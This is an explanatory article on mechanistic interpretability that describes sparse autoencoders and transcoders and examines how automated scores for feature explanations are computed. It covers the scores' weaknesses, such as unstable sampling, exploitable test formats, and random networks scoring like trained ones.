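# Can scores for individual features measure progress in reverse-engineering a neural network?

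## What is a feature, and what would it mean to reverse-engineer a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the computation inside it. This research is needed because nobody writes that computation down. Engineers choose the shape of the network and the training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. The resulting network works, but nobody can understand how just by reading its weights.

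In much recent work, researchers break a network's internal activity into many small units, have a language model write a short description of when each unit is active, and score the description by how well it predicts the unit's activity. How well the average score over thousands of units measures people's understanding of the network depends on what the units are and on what understanding a whole network would involve.

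### How a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The values it computes along the way are called activations. They depend on the input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

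Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field, each layer adds two contributions to a running total. An attention step moves information between positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The entries that come out of this function are the layer's neurons. Leaving aside some rescaling, the running total after L layers, which researchers call the residual stream, is

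h(L) = h(0) + attention(1) + MLP(1) + … + attention(L) + MLP(L)

where h(0) is the vector for the token at the start. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what one layer contributed, or take that contribution out and put another in its place.

Researchers usually measure the performance of a whole network by its next-token loss. The loss at each position in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average over many positions. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. Training lowers the loss, and interpretability researchers later use it to measure how much a change to the network has damaged its performance.

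### Why single neurons make poor units

The neuron is the obvious place to look for meaningful parts, and some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and knowing that one is active tells us rather little about the input.

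The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. For example, a network with only two numbers to record five properties can give each property its own direction in the plane, 72 degrees from its neighbours. A later layer can read off a property by measuring how far the activation extends in that property's direction. If only one property is present, at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. The layer can then subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the property that is present.

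The scheme fails when two properties that are not neighbours are present together. Each then reads 0.19, while the absent property between them reads 0.62, so the same rule misses both present properties and wrongly detects the absent one. Superposition therefore works well only for sparse properties, meaning those that are seldom present. If each property occurs in one input in a thousand, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in one input in a million. Elhage and collaborators trained small networks on artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and found that the networks stored more properties than they had dimensions when the properties were sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, adds that rare properties are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need their own directions with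 less interference.

On this account, a neuron is just one axis of the space, and many of the meaningful directions lie at an angle to it. Each neuron therefore helps represent many unrelated properties.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the network predicts that token perfectly but can do no better than chance among the other three, for a loss of about 0.82. If it fires on two kinds, the network always has two equally likely tokens to choose between, and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues had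 hoped to avoid polysemantic neurons by training networks in which very few neurons are active at once, but they gave up on this approach, partly for this reason.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

The other course is to leave the network alone and search its activations for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes an activation vector x and rebuilds it from a few directions out of a large dictionary:

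x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + fₙ(x)·vₙ + b + ε(x)

Each v is a direction of length 1 that stays the same for all inputs. Each f is a number, zero or larger, that gives the strength of one feature on a given input. Nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one input. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the sum of features does not reproduce.

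A small example shows what the error term does. The activation is x = (3.6, 4.4, 2.2), and the offset is zero. The dictionary holds ten directions, but only two are active, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 5 and v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) at strength 2. Their sum is (3, 4, 0) + (0, 1.2, 1.6) = (3, 5.2, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0.6, −0.8, 0.6). The squared length of the error is 1.36, about 4 percent of the activation's 37.16. A perfect explanation of both features would explain (3, 5.2, 1.6), but the network goes on to compute with (3.6, 4.4, 2.2).

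*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) writes the decomposition with the error as a separate term. In the paper's SAEs for a 70-million-parameter language model, the error accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance of the activations. Other papers omit the term and use an "approximately equal" sign, which is harmless as long as the reader remembers that the error has been left out.

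The SAE computes the feature strengths by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding a constant to each entry, and applying a ReLU. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most of the strengths to zero, and the researcher chooses how heavily to weight it. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features and usually a larger reconstruction error.

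The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the same 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. They took no position on whether a network is fundamentally made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour. Some papers use the term "latents" instead, and in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) find "feature" a better fit for the units of a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, than for the directions in an SAE's dictionary. For scoring, it is best to count every unit the decomposition produces as a feature, whether or not anyone can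 say what it stands for. If units without a clear meaning were excluded, the average score could hardly be low.

An SAE describes the state of the network at one point, but not how the network gets from one state to the next. To describe that step, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again as a sum of a few features, so it can stand in for the MLP. One of their transcoder features, in the first layer of the language model GPT-2 small, gets its strongest direct input from the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so "Polish surnames" is a fair short explanation of it.

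Transcoders also make it easier to describe how features affect one another. Suppose a researcher finds, on one text, that an SAE feature for Polish surnames helps to activate another SAE feature on the far side of an MLP. The researcher can't tell from this whether Polish surnames would do the same in a different sentence, or whether English surnames would, because the MLP's neurons respond differently to each input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of one feature to another in a later layer, at a given token, is the earlier feature's strength on that input multiplied by a fixed number. That number is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature reads. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, but it covers only the direct route and leaves out influence that travels through attention.

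### What a complete account would contain

Many interpretability researchers would be content with useful tools, such as a detector for one kind of bad behaviour. Others want to understand the whole network. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as "to fully understand how neural networks work", and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as completely reverse-engineering a model's computations. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) gives a reason for wanting completeness. A claim such as "this model will never lie" covers everything the model might do, including on inputs unlike any that its developers tested. A complete set of features might give researchers a finite list to go through one by one. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

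Nobody has defined exactly what it would mean to finish reverse-engineering a network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and Gao concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition either (some of his readers doubt that it is attainable at all). But the tests he proposes make the aim fairly clear. He wants explanations that people can understand, and the network should perform as well as before when activations computed from those explanations replace the real ones. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A printout of the weights preserves the network's behaviour exactly without explaining any of it. People can easily understand the statement "it predicts the next word", but it leaves out almost everything needed to reproduce that behaviour.

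An account that met both demands would have to specify what the units are, what each one stands for, and how they together compute the output. One of OpenAI's examples shows all three on a small scale. In the programming language Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI trained a language model with the great majority of its weights forced to zero, which makes it far easier to analyse than an ordinary model. It then looked for the circuit, or set of parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, that picks the closing mark.

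The units here are a handful of the model's own components, including two neurons in the first MLP. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Someone who had only the two neurons' labels would know what the neurons respond to but not how the model produces the right closing mark.

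Even the choice of units is open to dispute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues for decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations, partly because decompositions of activations have not yet matched the network's real mechanisms satisfactorily. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an account matches the causes at work in the network, and they test it by intervening on the network.

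In an ablation, researchers remove part of the network, or hold it at a reference value such as zero or its average over many texts, and see what changes. OpenAI found that the quotation-mark circuit still did its job after they deleted the rest of the model, and that the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

Researchers can replace part of a network with a substitute they understand better, such as a transcoder in place of an MLP, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. A substitute can compute the right output differently from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues also perturb individual features and check whether the effects on the original network match the predictions from their account.

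A feature-level score measures how well a short text predicts when a given feature is active, which is one part of saying what the feature stands for. The score doesn't cover the choice of units or the connections between them. This leaves open how much anyone knows about the network as a whole, even if thousands of features have good scores.

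## How is the explanation of one feature scored, and how reliable is the number?

Every method for scoring an explanation tests whether a reader who knows only the explanation can tell where the feature is active. The reader is nearly always a language model, because one SAE can have a hundred thousand features, too many to check by hand. The methods differ in what the model has to guess and in which texts are used for the test. Much of the trouble with these scores comes from the choice of texts.

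### Guessing the activation at every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the oldest method, simulation, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) lay out the steps in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and picked, for each neuron, the 20 that activated it most strongly. They showed these to GPT-4 together with the activations and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then received the explanation without the activations and predicted how active the neuron would be at every token of the test texts. The score is the correlation between the real and the simulated activations:

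r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)² ]

Here aₜ is the real activation at token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and the bars stand for averages over all tokens. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

For example, an invented feature has the explanation "Polish surnames" and is tested on a text of ten words, each a single token. Its activation is 8 on "Kowalski", 4 on "Warsaw", and 0 on the other eight. The simulator predicts 10 for "Kowalski", 5 for "Novak", which is a Czech surname, and 0 for the rest, including "Warsaw". The numerator is 62 and the denominator is √(65.6 × 102.5) = 82, so r is 0.76. Identifying the word with the strongest activation outweighs missing "Warsaw" and wrongly predicting activation on "Novak". Predictions of 2 and 1 instead of 10 and 5 would give the same score, because r doesn't depend on their scale.

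A neuron's activity can be predictable without mattering much to the network, so Bills and colleagues also tried a test by intervention. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the network's output probabilities moved:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the shift in the output under the simulated activations, and D(average) is the shift when the neuron stays at its average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

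OpenAI reported that the vast majority of neuron explanations scored badly, while over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. When the team searched that layer for directions that were easier to explain, those it found averaged 0.718. This fits the idea that neurons are the wrong units, though the search optimised the score itself, so some of the improvement may be an artefact. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because most later work scores SAE features.

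### Yes-or-no scores

An SAE feature is silent on nearly all text, so the hard part of predicting it is knowing when it is active at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) therefore treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a language model called the scorer reads the explanation and a short text, and answers whether the text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens of the text carry marks, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marks are on the right tokens in some texts and on arbitrary tokens in others. The same formula serves for both:

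score = ½ × (share of true cases with the answer "yes" + share of false cases with the answer "no")

Paulo and colleagues test each feature on 100 texts that activate it, ten from each tenth of its range of strength, and 100 texts that don't. Suppose the explanation is "Polish surnames", and the scorer correctly answers "yes" to 80 of the active texts and wrongly answers "yes" to 5 of the inactive ones. The detection score is then ½ × (0.80 + 0.95) = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

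Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. With the open model Llama 70B as scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, against $3,600 by the cheaper of two forms of simulation.

The scoring methods also fail in different ways. One feature in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing because a marked "is" fits that description. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs appear in all kinds of text. The explanation of another feature, which fires on web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address activates the feature.

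Two further scores from the same paper give each text a number instead of a verdict. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text x, compared with a filler description:

v(x) = log p(x | explanation) − log p(x | filler)

Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and the text into vectors, and v(x) is the cosine of the angle between them. In both cases the final score is the chance that a random active text has a higher v than a random inactive one, which is called the AUROC. If three active texts have v values of 3, 2 and 0.5 and two inactive texts have 1 and 0, the active text has the higher v in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83.

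Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. At least the first three scores, then, track something people recognise as a good explanation.

A feature can also have a clear effect on the output without a clear pattern in the input. In one case, activating a feature made the model produce words to do with reputation, yet the feature's detection score was only 0.6. For such cases Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring. They change a feature while the model writes, and test whether the altered text makes the explanation more probable to another language model than ordinary text does:

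S = average of log p(explanation | altered text) − average of log p(explanation | ordinary text)

Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than features with high scores, so a low score for predicting activity is weak evidence that a feature is meaningless.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025) do without the explanation altogether in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, sees five short texts with some tokens marked. Four of them activate the feature and one does not, and the judge has to pick the odd one out. The four active texts all come from the same tenth of the feature's range of strength. If pₖ is the share of right answers for the k-th tenth, then

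score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10

and guessing gives 0.2. A judge who always finds the intruder in the upper five tenths and finds it half the time in the lower five would score 0.75.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from a small language model and were right 65 percent of the time, or 78 percent for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 0.8, and one in seven scored below 0.3. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores put the features in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85) but tended to be lower.

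The intruder test checks whether a feature's active texts have something in common, separately from whether the explanation names it. Detection scores combine the two. If a feature scores well on the intruder test and badly on detection, the explanation is probably the problem. However, the intruder is an unrelated text, so the task is fairly easy, and a feature that responded to only half of all Polish surnames could still get a perfect score.

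### Misses, false alarms and the choice of texts

An explanation can go wrong in two directions. It misses when the feature is active on a text that doesn't fit the explanation, and it gives a false alarm when a text fits but the feature is silent. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) sort the existing scores by how they treat these errors in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Three of the basic measures are

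recall = texts that are active and fit / texts that are active

precision = texts that are active and fit / texts that fit

intersection over union = texts that are active and fit / texts that are active or fit

In one example, an image network has a neuron for pets, and the test set consists of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on intersection over union.

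Testing an explanation only on the texts or images that activate a feature most strongly measures recall alone, so a broad explanation such as "animal" scores higher than a narrower one. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most existing evaluations test explanations this way.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels, or adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including intersection over union and ordinary correlation. AUROC failed, as did correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, the method Bills and colleagues used for their simulation scores.

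The score also depends on which texts the explainer is given when it writes the explanation. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues' explainer was given only the strongest examples and produced "the concept of a buffer". With examples from the whole range of strengths, its explanation also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But a wider sample can also make the pattern harder to find. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a sensible explanation about food and leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague remark about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

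Rare features are a harder problem, because the score doesn't show how many of an explanation's "yes" answers would be wrong on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data, but in the test set the feature is active in half the texts. The Polish-surname explanation identifies 80 percent of active texts and gives false alarms on 5 percent of inactive ones, so 80 of its 85 "yes" answers in the balanced test are right. If the feature were active in one text in a thousand, then in 100,000 ordinary texts the explanation would find 80 of the 100 active ones and give 4,995 false alarms. Its score would still be 0.875, but fewer than 2 percent of its "yes" answers would be right.

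Even a scorer that makes no mistakes on 100 inactive texts could have a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms in the larger sample. In an account of a whole network, such errors would recur across thousands of features.

Random inactive texts are also too easy. They rarely contain any surname, so they can't show whether "Polish surnames" should have been "Slavic surnames" or just "surnames". EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this software, calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. A better test includes near misses. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 active texts, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 inactive texts on which a similar feature fires. The explanations come from a separate set of articles, and each of two language models tests the other's explanations rather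 than its own. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) says the near misses should also suit the claim. A feature for a grammatical pattern should still fire when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for one particular word doesn't have to.

### Features with holes in them

A false alarm may come from the feature rather than the explanation. A feature that seems to stand for harmful requests may fire on some of them but not on others that look just the same. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, with no explanation, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

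The study applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of its 1,347 features with an explanation score of 0.9 or more, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (just under 2 percent) had 0.2 or less. GPT-4.1-mini might have written bad examples, so human raters compared some of the texts that had failed to activate the feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. The raters called 79 percent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, against 83 percent for texts that did activate the feature.

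Six percent isn't a large share, but it comes from a favourable sample. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features and kept 2,061, after dropping those that were too rare and those that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger. One known cause is that a specific feature, such as one for algebra, takes over some of the cases that a general one for mathematics should cover. The general feature then has gaps that nobody would guess from the texts that activate it.

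### Scoring the same feature twice

A score should come out roughly the same if someone repeats the test with equally good texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this for SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored about 250 features per experiment and changed one thing at a time: the source of the texts (four collections), the random draw of active examples (five draws), the model that writes the explanation (two models) or its wording (three paraphrases). Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing they used purity, which measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that fit its explanation. They summed up the results as

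reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the differences between features are noise. By the usual convention, anything under 0.5 is poor. These are the values for Pythia-160M:

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
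| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Source of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores are fairly stable when only the wording changes, but vary widely when the texts change. One feature received nearly the same explanation in all five draws of texts, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. For every score except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict.

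Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, but the design usually accounted for little of the variance in the scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the choice of examples accounted for 50 percent of the variance according to the paper's full breakdown (its main text gives 59), the source of the texts for 38 percent, and the SAE design for 2 percent. The design accounted for 3 percent or less in every case except detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15 percent.

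Averaging over many features removes most of the noise from detection scores, but not from simulation scores. In the draws van der Ben and colleagues list, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the average simulation score went from 0.08 in one draw to 0.52 in another.

Some of this instability comes from the set-up of these tests. The detection tests used about ten active and ten inactive texts per feature. A scorer that is right 80 percent of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98 on 20 texts by luck alone, whereas 200 texts would narrow this range to between 0.74 and 0.86. The simulation prompt printed in the paper also calls for one number per text, not one per token, so the correlation is computed from very few points. Reliability is also bound to look low when features hardly differ in their scores, as with detection,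 where most scores were close to 0.6. Larger tests would probably show higher reliability, but small tests are common because they take less compute. Van der Ben and colleagues sensibly recommend repeating the draw and reporting how much the scores change.

### High scores without reading the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that some fuzzing tests can be passed without using the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 small. Each active example is a 17-token excerpt cut around the strongest activation, so the token with that activation is nearly always the ninth. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Across 500 random features, this rule scored 0.979, while language models that had read the explanations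 scored 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. When he assumed random positions for the marks in the inactive texts, the rule still scored 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

The simulation data that OpenAI released has a similar weakness. It lists each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so its score can't depend on that order. But a method can beat GPT-4 on this test by separating active texts from inactive ones, without identifying which tokens matter.

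The published scores may still be informative. In the few stored fuzzing tests where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each scorer, the language models showed no sign of following it. Chen also scored 49 features on the cropped texts and again on natural ones, where the strongest activation could be anywhere. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features kept roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. So the level of a score means little unless we know what a rule that ignores the explanation would score on the same test. It is still unclear whether the ranking of features suffers.

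### Where explanations fail

A low score doesn't reveal whether the explanation is bad or the feature has no pattern to explain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *DECODE*, a visual tool that helps people tell these cases apart. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had explanations from three language models, with three scores for each explanation. Three interpretability researchers spent about two hours each sorting features into five groups:

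- well explained
- missed syntax, where the explanations overlook a shared surface pattern such as a word ending
- missed context, where they overlook a shared topic or tone
- noisy activation, where the active texts have no common pattern
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary

The researchers put 45 to 51 percent of the features in the first group and 43 to 46 percent in the noisy one. If so, most failures come from the SAE, and better explanations wouldn't fix them. But each researcher assigned a final group by hand to only about a hundred features, and a simple classifier extended these judgments to the rest. The classifier's labels agreed rather poorly with a reference set of 233 features that one of the tool's developers had labelled with the help of a language model. The broad split may well be right, but the exact percentages aren't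 very reliable.

Kim and colleagues also tested a rule that used scores alone in place of the human judgment. It recognised only 10 percent of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58 percent of them as well explained. The cut-off was an average score of 0.35, which is below what guessing should give. A stricter cut-off would let fewer noisy features through but would also reject some good ones.

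One kind of failure can't be detected by any test of a single feature. One researcher found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each explanation described its own feature well enough, and the researcher noticed the fault only when looking at the two features together.

### What a careful score establishes

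Still, explanations do carry information, and a careful test can show how much. The cleanest evidence comes from Chen's natural texts, where Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers, reached an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations. When Chen shuffled the explanations among the features, the correlation dropped to 0.013, and the right explanation scored higher than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. An open model with 8 billion parameters showed a smaller gap, 0.194 against 0.019. In a similar control for their fuzzing test, Paulo and colleagues found a median score of about 0.76 for real explanations and 0.51 for random ones.

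If a test uses new texts from the feature's whole range, includes near misses, and gives the same result on several draws, a good score shows that the explanation predicts when the feature is active in text of that kind, and so is more than a plausible story. Reporting misses and false alarms separately shows which way the explanation errs. These results are enough to reject bad explanations, choose between two rival ones, or pick features for closer study, and the test takes little enough compute to run on every feature in a dictionary.

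The predictions can still be rough. A correlation of 0.331 means they account for about 11 percent of the variance in a feature's activity. A good score also does not show that the pattern came from training, because Chen notes that features from networks with random weights can score well too.

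## Does a high average score show that learned computation has been found?

Averages over many features vary less than single scores, and researchers still use them to compare whole networks. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) compares a language model in which only the most active neurons can fire with an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Explanations of 100 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.866 on average in the first model and 0.605 in the second, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5.

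The sparse model's neurons are clearly easier to describe. But this doesn't show that researchers also know more about what the model learned unless a network that has learned nothing would get a low score.

### Scores for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

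- the trained model
- the model as it was before training, with its initial random weights
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained input and output vectors for each token left in place
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector

In the networks with random weights, the word "Warsaw" has a meaningless vector, but it is the same vector every time. The control instead gives "Warsaw" a new vector at each occurrence, so the network receives no information about which words the text contains.

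Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write the explanations and to do the fuzzing test, which involves judging whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. The scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped, and both were far from the control. In the largest model, the trained network's scores even dropped in the later layers. Detection scores overlapped similarly.

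A worse dictionary didn't necessarily lower the scores either. For the billion-parameter model, the team deliberately trained poor SAEs with only twice as many features as the activation has dimensions and four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones, but their features had similar fuzzing scores. The scores did fall sharply in later layers when an SAE was trained on only a million tokens, so they can at least detect a badly undertrained dictionary.

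The first version of the paper suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned. The revised version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, claims only that a high average score is not enough to show that the features reflect learned computation. It leaves open how many of them do. The experiments support this narrower claim much better, because they compare scores and don't examine what the trained network does with its features.

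### Single words and wider concepts

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' features were simpler, so they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, measured over the texts that activate the feature most strongly. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on 20 different tokens has an entropy of log 20, or about 3.0.

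The networks do differ on this measure. Entropy rises from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent broader concepts. It tends to be lower in random networks and doesn't rise in this way.

These examples come from the largest model. In layer 8 of the trained network, one feature is active on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. In layer 12 of the untrained network, one feature is active on "trainers", whether the text is about sports coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. In layer 28 of a network with random weights, one feature is active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

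In random networks, features that are active on more distinct tokens tend to have worse explanations. The trained network also has some features that are active on many different tokens and still have good explanations, and these are the best candidates for something learned. The average score doesn't distinguish them from features for a single token, which can score just as well.

Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, though. The noise control has the highest entropy, but its features mean nothing. Entropy can also miss learned features. In one of their dictionaries for a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Such a feature has an entropy near 0, but the network has to use the surrounding text to compute it.

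### Why random networks have explainable features

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose the input vector x is built from a few active properties z, so that x = Dz plus a little noise, where the columns of D are the properties' directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

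Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same few properties are still there, now in the directions given by WD. An SAE can find these directions as easily as the old ones, at least if the multiplication doesn't amplify the noise too much. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so the derivation doesn't fully apply to them, but in a small simulation the structure also survived a ReLU layer.

The second possible reason is that random layers add sparsity. The team trained SAEs on artificial data built from 512 sparse properties in 256 dimensions, and on random noise with the same mean and variance. The SAEs needed far fewer active features to describe the structured data, but the difference was small after both kinds of data passed through a random two-layer network. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network.

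Heap and colleagues don't decide between the two. The second may help explain why SAEs can reconstruct a random network's activations so well, but it can't by itself explain the fuzzing scores, because a feature gets a good explanation only if its activity follows something in the text. The obvious candidate is the identity of the current token, which even a random network carries to later layers because the residual stream starts from the token's vector.

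### Using random networks as a baseline

If random networks preserve simple features, then "fires on the word *trainers*" is a correct explanation of a feature in a random network, and it should score high on the fuzzing test. A high average of such scores is therefore not evidence of learning.

Earlier work had found a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. They found many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature", and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical typesetting. They couldn't make sense of the second group, and concluded from looking at the features that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would. This agrees with the entropy results, so there is probably a real difference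 that the average fuzzing score doesn't detect.

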